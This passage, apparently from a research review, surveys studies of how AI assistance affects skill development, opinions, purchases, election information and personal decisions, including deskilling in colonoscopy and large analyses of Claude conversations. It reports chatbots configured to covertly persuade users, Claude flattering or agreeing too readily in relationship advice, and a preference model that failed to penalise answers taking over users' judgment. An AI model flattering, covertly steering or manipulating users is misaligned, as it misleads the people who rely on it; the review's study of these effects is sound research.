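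*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) looked at how much people still think for themselves when help is available. In the study, 124 adults solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five logical clues. Everyone worked alone at the start and again at the end. For 20 minutes in between, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object at a time. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle, and each request lost them a tenth of a point in one group and nearly twice that in the other.

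All three groups gained skill on average, though those with AI help may have gained less. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. In the final phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI.

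People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved slightly more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra minute of independent work during the 20 minutes went with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. This is also only a correlation, since people who enjoy puzzles may both think longer and learn more.

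### When people learn more with AI

AI can also improve what people can do without it. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some were allowed to use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although a gap that size could more easily be due to chance. Part of the first gain may have come from cheating, since students with AI access broke the rules of the first test more often. The researchers found no cheating on the second test.

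The tasks may explain why these results differ from those of Liu and colleagues. People who already know how to add fractions mainly need practice, and they don't get it if an AI gives them the answer. Students who know almost nothing about gene editing need explanations, which chatbots are good at giving. The Middlebury students with AI access spent a smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The few who had the AI write for them had lost their advantage a week later, but there were probably fewer than ten of them.

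The laboratory study also kept both groups working on the topic for about the same time, whereas students at home can use AI to finish early. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that between early 2023 and late 2025, the average time high school students spent on a math word problem fell by 31%, while the time they spent on graphing problems stayed about the same. The researchers behind the data suspect that some students were using AI to answer word problems within seconds. Students could therefore learn more per hour with AI but still learn less overall if they work for fewer hours.

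Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Removal experiments that find a loss are therefore not typical of research on AI and learning. But many studies in this field test tutors that researchers have restricted or adapted to help people learn, so the average may be weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

Trials of AI tutors in ordinary teaching have found gains of different sizes. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics among 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers planned and led the lessons, students worked with Google's Gemini in pairs, and only about 2% of the AI's messages gave direct solutions. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied a practice website with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools and found gains of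 only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the website's gains without the tutor.

These trials tested whether adding AI improves a course, not what happens when students lose a tool they are used to. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) comes closer to testing that, because most students took the exams on paper under supervision. Classes whose instructors had designed their own AI tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher. This is good evidence that using AI in a course need not weaken unaided performance, at least when the AI is designed for that course.

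### Endoscopists in Poland

Professionals already have the skills students are still learning, so AI might affect them differently. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another experiment, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library then did substantially worse on an unaided test.

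The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. Doctors mainly look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

The figure of about 6% in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a 2025 clinical study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, with a margin of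 error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published criticisms. The before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although one would expect them to if the doctors had really become less skilled. Sánchez adds that seasonal changes or other trends could have affected a comparison of two three-month periods.

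Advanced growths are less common, so 1,443 examinations may be too few to show a fall in their detection. The drop in the main measure remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The missing times are a stronger objection. If the centres were busier after the AI arrived and the doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. They might also have hurried because they had got used to the AI pointing out growths. That would be an effect of the AI, but perhaps an easily reversible one.

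### No clear loss in Norway

A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The rates for experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Six doctors did worse after AI was taken away than before they had it, five did better and two stayed about the same.

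| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided examinations compared | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Timing of the later examinations | While the doctors used AI in other examinations | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Change in detection rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |

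Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. A Polish endoscopist might have examined one patient with AI and the next without it, half expecting the AI to draw a box around anything suspicious. The Norwegian doctors had lost the AI altogether and had time to readjust. If this is right, the Polish study detected a habit of relying on the AI that fades once the AI is gone.

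The two studies also counted different things. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, most of the extra adenomas doctors found with AI were smaller than 10 mm, and many were 5 mm or less. If doctors stop looking carefully for the smallest growths because the software usually marks them, the resulting drop in detection would largely not show up in the Norwegian measure. That drop would matter less to patients, because very small polyps seldom become cancer. The Norwegian doctors also judged size by eye, which is imprecise.

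The experienced Norwegian doctors may have had little chance to become dependent on the AI, because it didn't noticeably help them. Some of the endoscopists found its sound alerts disturbing. The less experienced doctors did benefit from it, but on average about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last. They probably improved over that time, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

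The Norwegian trial included too few doctors to rule out a loss either. For the experienced group, plausible results range from a fall to about 23% up to a rise to about 31%. The lower end would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the introduction of AI, though over that long a period it is hard to separate the effect of AI from ordinary learning. Together these studies make a large and lasting loss among endoscopists less likely, but a temporary or smaller one is still plausible.

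### Lasting loss across a profession

Removal experiments show that people can do worse on some tasks soon after losing an AI that gave them answers, but not how long the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes and acknowledge that the effect might be gone hours or days later.

Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that uses 30 months of data on 26,811 secondary students in China. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their scores in closed-book exams fell. They also did worse in later entrance exams. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so some of these students may have started using it because they were already losing interest in school. Contractor and Reyes report that the drop in exam performance was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, and that AI users did as well in exams as other students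 if they spent as long on their homework.

Evidence from earlier technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite research on pilots who, after years of automation, could still largely fly by hand but had become worse at noticing a problem, working out its cause and deciding what to do next. The pilots may be the better comparison because chatbots help with this second kind of skill, but this is only an analogy.

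No study has yet shown a lasting loss of skill across a whole profession. Such a loss could happen without any individual getting worse, if experienced people retire and their successors never learn to work without AI. Comparing doctors with their earlier selves would not detect this, because someone who trains with AI from the first day has no earlier results without it. A hospital would have to train some doctors with AI and others without, then test both groups without AI several years later. This comparison will become harder as AI spreads, because fewer trainees will learn without it.

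## Experiments on how an always-available assistant shifts opinions and choices

An assistant can change what people think and choose even if it leaves their skills intact. Suppose an employee has to pick one of four pension plans by Friday. She asks a chatbot before asking a colleague because it answers immediately at any hour. It suggests the second plan, and she then compares the other plans with that one instead of weighing all four equally. She could read the brochures, but that would take an evening and the answer looks sensible. If thousands of employees facing the same choice ask the same chatbot, many will start from the second plan too.

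An always-available assistant can influence people without anyone intending it. It might suggest one plan over another simply because more web pages mention it. People treat the first answer as their starting point because they have nothing yet to compare it with, and checking seems a waste of effort if most answers turn out to be right. Since different models share many errors, switching chatbots may not remove the slant.

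People may also resist a chatbot less than they would another person. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many thought its position was fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites earlier research that offers another reason, that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them.

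### Writing with a slanted assistant

In the best-known early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* reports that these people's posts, as judged by 500 others, leaned towards the assistant's side, as did their answers in a survey about social media afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice the bias, and a repeat of the experiment on another topic also shifted people's views.

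The posts alone are weak evidence that opinions changed, because a writer in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence she doesn't believe. The survey answers are better evidence, but people who have just written that social media is good may want to sound consistent a few minutes later, so some of the change could be short-lived.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same kind of effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about contentious issues, such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, while an assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. In a later survey, their views had moved towards the assistant's position. Most described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news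 site.

The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This surprised them, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that some preparation does seem to help in conversations. The results may differ because a forewarned person can dispute a chatbot's claim, whereas a suggestion she accepts while writing becomes part of her own argument.

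The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant in all of these writing experiments. The results show that an assistant can shift the opinions of people who are not debating with it and feel no pressure, but they do not show how much an ordinary product, with its much weaker slant, would do so.

### Conventional choices

An assistant's suggestions may lean toward whatever is popular without anyone choosing that slant. Language models learn to predict likely text, so a model asked for a romantic film is more likely to name *Titanic* than something obscure. In *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (CBS News, 2026), Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, says the most likely continuation is "by definition" average.

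Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect*, first tested this with old data from 1,000 American Facebook users. They repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that a user already followed and had it pick one. They gave a generic agent no information about the user, and a personalised agent the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Both agents picked more popular pages than random selection from the same pairs did, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. The effects are small, and the random picks are only a stand-in for the choices users would have made themselves.

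The second experiment compared agents' choices with people's real ones. Each of 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and agents then chose the same number for them. This time the personalised agents worked from a summary of each person's ChatGPT history.

| Compared with people's own choices | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | 2.20 standard deviations lower | 0.74 higher |
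| How evenly they covered different categories | 0.29 higher | No clear difference |
| How much the items differed from one another | 0.29 higher | 0.18 lower |

The generic agent chose far more popular titles than people did, although its selections were slightly more varied. The personalised agent avoided popular titles but gave each person a somewhat narrower selection. It was also poor at recognising unusual taste, since people who chose obscure films were generally no more likely than others to get them from their agent, unless the agent could see what they had already picked in that category.

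In these comparisons the AI made the choice alone, which goes further than giving advice. The same experiment also tested something closer to influence by availability. ChatGPT sorted the lists for some participants, with its preferred items first, while others saw them in random order. The sorting made almost no difference to how popular or varied people's own choices were, so a slanted order may have little effect when people can easily see all the options. But a chatbot usually names three or four films instead of showing 150, and the experiment did not test how people choose when they see only those few.

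A shopping experiment described in ProMarket, an economics publication, comes closer to ordinary use. Some participants shopped with a standard online search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards expensive products. People with chatbots spent more than those who only searched, even when the chatbot had no instruction to raise spending. The increase was largest with the steering version, at over one euro from a small budget. The products chatbot users bought had no better Amazon ratings than the others, but ratings are a crude measure of quality, so some of these people may have got something they liked better.

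### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence on how much a slanted chatbot changes opinions in daily use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

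Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because the experiments assign people to conversations that chatbots can't force them to have in real life.

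Research on open persuasion suggests why the difference is so large. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that can only occasionally mention tax policy while helping with a household budget can't supply nearly as much information.

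The effect of the open conversation would probably stay larger for a while, too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at that rate, 8 or 9 would remain, much more than the covert chatbot achieved in two months.

The effect could be larger than 1 point in other situations. Participants already had a view on the policy for the chatbot to argue against, but the employee choosing a pension plan may have none. People may defer more on unfamiliar matters, or when they hand over a moral judgment that they can't easily check. Some topics also come up far more often than economic policy. For example, someone with a chronic illness might ask about it every day.

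Eight weeks is also short compared with how long people may use an assistant. If opinions kept shifting at the same pace, they would move 6 or 7 points in a year, but the effect could just as well level off after the first month. Opinion surveys also miss influence that works by leaving something out. An employee who never hears about the fourth pension plan can't choose it, but a survey would show no change in her opinion of it.

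### Slants nobody intended

An accidental slant should usually be weaker than the one in this experiment, where the chatbot was told to argue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two situations. Models told to argue for a side moved people's political views, but ordinary informational conversations with the same kind of model had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. So a chatbot can have a political leaning without passing it on in a single conversation.

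*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reported a different result for voice conversations, in which opinions shifted even when the AI had no explicit instructions to persuade. The pattern of shifts was also more complicated than if the AI had merely agreed with everyone. The two studies differ in topic and setting as well as in the use of speech, so it is unclear which of these matters. Together they suggest that accidental slants can shift opinions, but not reliably.

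A chatbot can persuade people without aiming to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. One version of the AI had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. It reduced belief in the theory by about 12 points, and the researchers detected no difference between its effect and that of a version that tried to persuade. The facts it supplied were accurate but favored one side of the argument. If training led a chatbot to mention a medical procedure's benefits more often than its risks, its accurate answers could presumably influence patients in the same way.

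Developers can also pass on slants that already exist in the material their models learn from. The Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a British research organisation, warns that AI may reproduce "dark patterns", the tricks that websites use to push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. A model could learn from thousands of shopping pages that the expensive option usually comes first, without anyone at the AI company intending it.

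So far there is little sign of large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over into the real world. The lack of large effects is good evidence against very powerful persuasion, since political campaigns have strong reasons to use it. It is weaker evidence against small accidental slants, which could exist without any campaign and would be hard to see in election results.

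### A small shift among many voters

Simple arithmetic shows how a small effect could matter in an election. The polling centre AP-NORC (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 21% of US adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or issue on the ballot in the November 2026 midterms. As an illustration, suppose that all of them did so, that they were as likely to vote as everyone else, and that AI moved support among them by 1 percentage point towards the same candidate. The average shift among all voters would then be

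0.21 × 1 = 0.21 percentage points

Among a million voters, 2,100 would change sides. In a two-candidate race, each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap would change by 4,200 votes, or 0.42 percentage points. This could change the winner only in a race closer than that. Pollsters would probably miss the shift, since AP-NORC's poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points.

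This example is not an estimate of what happened in 2026. The 1 point comes from eight weeks of deliberate argument about a policy, whereas a voter might ask a chatbot about a candidate once. The covert chatbot also argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects would partly cancel out across a population. The example assumes a slant that favours the same side for everyone, whichever chatbot they use. However, 10% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for, and advice might move these people by more than a point.

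### Wrong answers about how to vote

A chatbot with no political slant can also affect an election by giving people the wrong date. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe an audit in which researchers asked seven AI services questions taken word for word from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

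In a nonprofit's audit, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that Anthropic, which makes Claude, thought some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the ordinary website.

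Voting rules are a hard subject for a system that gives everyone similar answers. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that deadlines, polling places and postal voting procedures differ between states and even between precincts, and change from one election to the next. An answer that is out of date or applies to another state can look exactly like a correct one.

In the AP-NORC poll, 12% of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. If each of them asked one question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about 0.7% of all adults would get a potentially misleading answer. In a state with five million adults, that is about 35,000 people. The real number could be lower, because the more accurate services may have more users and some people will check with their election office. A misleading answer also doesn't always cause someone to lose their vote.

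Asking a second chatbot may not reveal the first one's mistake, because both could give a voter the same wrong answer from the same web page. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* in The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots with addresses in every US county. Many of the chatbots' errors came from websites that themselves seemed to contain AI-written mistakes.

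## Records of what people ask AI to decide

Researchers have to study real conversations to learn which decisions people bring to an AI unprompted, because in an experiment they choose the topic and sometimes the chatbot's slant. Most real conversations are private, so the evidence comes mainly from AI companies and from volunteers who share their chat histories.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. All the conversations took place on Claude's public website, and two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

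Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by telling her that the forest is worthless scrubland. It could distort her value judgment by leading her to put economic needs first when she cares more about nature. It could distort her action by drafting a public comment that she sends in a hurry, even though it doesn't express her view.

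Researchers can rarely tell from a chat what someone truly values or what they do next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. A doctor has similar potential influence over every patient, because patients depend on the doctor's account of their illness, but most patients are not harmed by it.

### How common the risky conversations are

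Only AI models read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model first discarded about 93% as irrelevant, such as requests for help with code. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe. Failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild potential to distort beliefs, while confirming a delusion counted as severe. Asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild potential to distort actions, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life counted as severe. Anthropic published approximate rates in its summary of the study.

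| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The model also screened for four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, an inability to get through the day without it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. The more severe any of these factors was, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort something. This correlation may not be causal, since people in a crisis also have more personal decisions to ask about.

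About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, so the low overall rates partly reflect how often people use Claude for programming. A chatbot that people used mainly for personal advice could have a much higher rate even if it gave the same answers.

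Rare events can still add up to large numbers. The severe rate for beliefs was 0.076%, and Sharma and colleagues apply it to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

The 100 million figure is an assumption, and other chatbots have different users with different habits. The result also counts conversations, not people, and one person with a delusion may bring it up in many conversations.

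The 0.076% figure is uncertain. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is decent agreement, but severe potential to distort beliefs is so rare that even a low rate of false alarms would matter. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and the model would produce about 1,100 by wrongly rating one in a hundred of the 110,233 conversations as severe. A check of 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. In a separate test, the first model discarded about 12% of the conversations it should have kept, an error that could make the figure too low. The study is therefore better evidence that severe cases are rare than of the exact rate.

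### Signs of actual harm

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had happened. For beliefs, the main sign was that the user had adopted a false belief from the conversation, and sometimes acted on it. For value judgments and actions, the user had to express regret or resentment and connect it to the AI's influence. A user who only said they had made bad choices lately did not count.

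They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgments. Some users had become convinced that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and ended relationships or sent angry messages as a result. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and regretted it at once, and some of them later told Claude, "It wasn't me."

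Actual harm was much less common than potential harm. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and roughly a tenth as many had signs that this had happened. About 13,200 had the same potential to distort actions, and about 2% as many had signs that this had happened. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because people who regret following advice seldom return to the same conversation to say so. This is convincing for actions but less certain for beliefs, because the model had to classify a belief as false from one side's account, and the researchers had checked the model against only a handful of real cases.

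In most of the risky conversations, the user asked for the kind of response Claude gave. Someone might ask whether they were crazy to suspect a colleague. Claude would agree with the suspicion, and the user would treat that agreement as evidence and come back with a larger suspicion. Others asked what to text a partner, sent Claude's wording and returned for the next message. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their judgment and Claude going along with it, which is an extreme form of influence by availability.

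### Are people handing over more decisions?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion increased, most sharply around June 2025.

The share may have risen partly because users rated more conversations on personal topics, but it also rose within those topics, so this can't be the only cause. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, whereas a change caused only by the new models should have come at once. People may also have become more comfortable confiding in a chatbot.

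Alternatively, the models may have made fewer mistakes, so that fewer people complained about broken code and personal conversations made up more of what remained. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 24% in October 2024 to 16% a year later, which partly fits this explanation. But if the only change had been fewer complaints, the share of every other kind of conversation would have grown by only about a tenth, which is probably too little to account for a sharp rise. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any single cause.

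*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence over a longer period. It studies what people ask, not how the AI responds, and distinguishes requests for the AI to settle a personal question, which it calls "oracle" use, from requests for help that leave the person to settle it.

| Task | Oracle use | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Asking for several ways to read the text |
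| Judging right and wrong | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | "What should my fitness goals be?" | Asking how to go about choosing goals |
| Writing to someone | Asking for a finished message | Asking for edits to one's own draft |

An AI model sorted about 68,000 prompts from two public collections into these types. More than 90% of requests to understand someone or judge right and wrong were oracle use, compared with about half of requests for help with choosing or writing.

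The larger collection covers ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024. Over that period, requests to interpret or judge grew as a share of personal questions, while requests for options shrank. But as a share of all prompts, only requests to interpret rose clearly. The other collection dates from 2026 and has no earlier data to compare it with.

The evidence that oracle use kept rising until 2026 comes from 52 people in the United States, who let Cheng and colleagues analyse 140,834 messages they had sent to ChatGPT or Claude since December 2022. The share of oracle use rose fairly steadily over the whole period, with a correlation of 0.80 between the share and time, but the correlation doesn't measure how large the rise was. Requests for decisions and interpretations increased, while requests for options declined. All 52 people already used chatbots for personal matters, so they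 can't represent the public. The researchers also can't fully separate changes in people's habits from changes in the models or in which of the 52 were using them at the time.

They also ran an experiment that suggests people hand over more to an AI than to a person. They asked 520 people to discuss a decision they were unsure about, either with an AI or with what they thought was another participant. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages to the supposed AI and 11% of messages to the supposed human. Style may explain part of the difference, since an AI playing an ordinary person presumably sounds less confident.

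### Surprised users and satisfied users

Before the 52 volunteers saw the analysis of their messages, they ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 correctly named their most common one. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking and to underestimate how often they asked for an answer. In their written comments, 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" When the researchers asked the volunteers for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI in this way.

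The label for oracle use, "Tell me what to think or do", may have contributed to their discomfort. Few people would be proud of asking for that, although the category also includes asking for a plan for the evening. After seeing their results, 25 of the volunteers said they used AI about the right amount, 23 said too much and 4 said too little.

At the time of the conversation, people seem to like being told what to do. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this was true of all three kinds of distortion. This makes sense, since someone who asks for a finished message and gets one has good reason to be pleased. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but this is partly because the researchers identified these cases by the users' regret.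 Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Nobody offered these people a more cautious answer, so their ratings don't prove that they would have liked one less. Cheng and colleagues tested this directly with 200 people, who preferred answers that settled the question but thought answers that left it open would better help them "develop their own interpretation".

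If developers trained a chatbot on such ratings, they could reward the riskier answers, much as approval rewards reliance in Oberman's model. In practice they often use a preference model, a separate AI that learns from people's choices between answers and scores the chatbot's answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over someone's judgment, and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. The answers that the preference model scored highest took over the user's judgment about as often as the rest.

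So the preference model did not reliably discourage such answers, which matters for alignment training. But the test used invented conversations, and the AI that classified answers by whether they took over the user's judgment was inconsistent. Some of its classifications are also debatable. In one conversation, a user with a report due that afternoon hadn't eaten by one o'clock and asked the AI to "just decide for me". Both answers advised eating something and then returning to the report. One gave this advice as a series of orders and scored 0.84. The other added that the user knew their own situation best, asked what sounded doable, and scored −0.14. The researchers counted the first answer as the harmful one, but many hungry people would choose it, and it's hard to see what harm it would do.

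### When deferring is reasonable

People routinely defer to doctors, mechanics and more sensible friends, and they are often right to. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not harmful in itself, and suggest that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer. One of Cheng and colleagues' volunteers asked AI to make decisions in stressful times but preferred to work things out alone in calmer ones, which could be a sensible way to divide the work.

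Deferring to an AI may also be better than the available alternatives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. About 6% asked what to do in their personal lives, most often about health or work. Some said they were asking Claude because they couldn't afford or get access to a professional, so their alternative to imperfect advice may be no advice at all.

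Most people don't just do what the chatbot suggests, either. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) classified about 250,000 Claude conversations from spring 2026 and found that the user led and the AI assisted in 72% of them. Users took Claude's output without changes in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks but in only 13% of those with the highest stakes. This is good evidence that people in general have not stopped thinking for themselves, though a small minority may have. People can also rework an answer without questioning it. Someone could rewrite a break-up message five times without ever doubting the chatbot's view that the relationship should end.

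Whether deferring is wise depends mainly on the quality of the advice, which varies by topic. Anthropic found that Claude flattered users or agreed too readily in 9% of conversations where people asked for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. A chatbot hears only one side of a quarrel, and Claude gave in more often when users argued with it. People therefore have less reason to trust its advice about a partner than about a pension, even if both sound equally confident. Anthropic reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, flattered or agreed too readily half as often as its predecessor in a difficult test on relationship advice, so the 2025 figures may overstate the problem for current models.

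Conversation logs can't show whether deferring to AI helps or harms people. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, and the conversation ends with it recommending the move, the log doesn't show whether she moved. If she did, she might have done so anyway, or her sister might have given her the same advice. A researcher who knew that she had moved because of the chatbot would still have to find out whether she was better off. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and proposes interviewing users afterwards. Interviews could help show whether Claude changed someone's mind, but people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. To find that out, researchers would have to give AI advice to a randomly chosen group and compare their lives with other people's. Sharma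 and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. These results are a reason to doubt that deferring to AI does people much good, but they aren't evidence that it harms them.

Deferring to AI can also be reasonable for each person but risky for everyone together, because many people may receive similar advice. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the companies behind a few widely used systems would gain influence over what people value. To detect such effects, researchers would have to compare the advice thousands of people received on the same question, and then what those people did.

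## Cases from institutions and organisations

Institutions usually record how many submissions they receive and how long they take to handle them, whereas a chat log ends with the conversation. Some institutions now receive more papers, reports or filings than their staff can check. There are also records of what happens when an AI service that people have built their work or habits around changes owners or shuts down.

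### How a queue starts to grow

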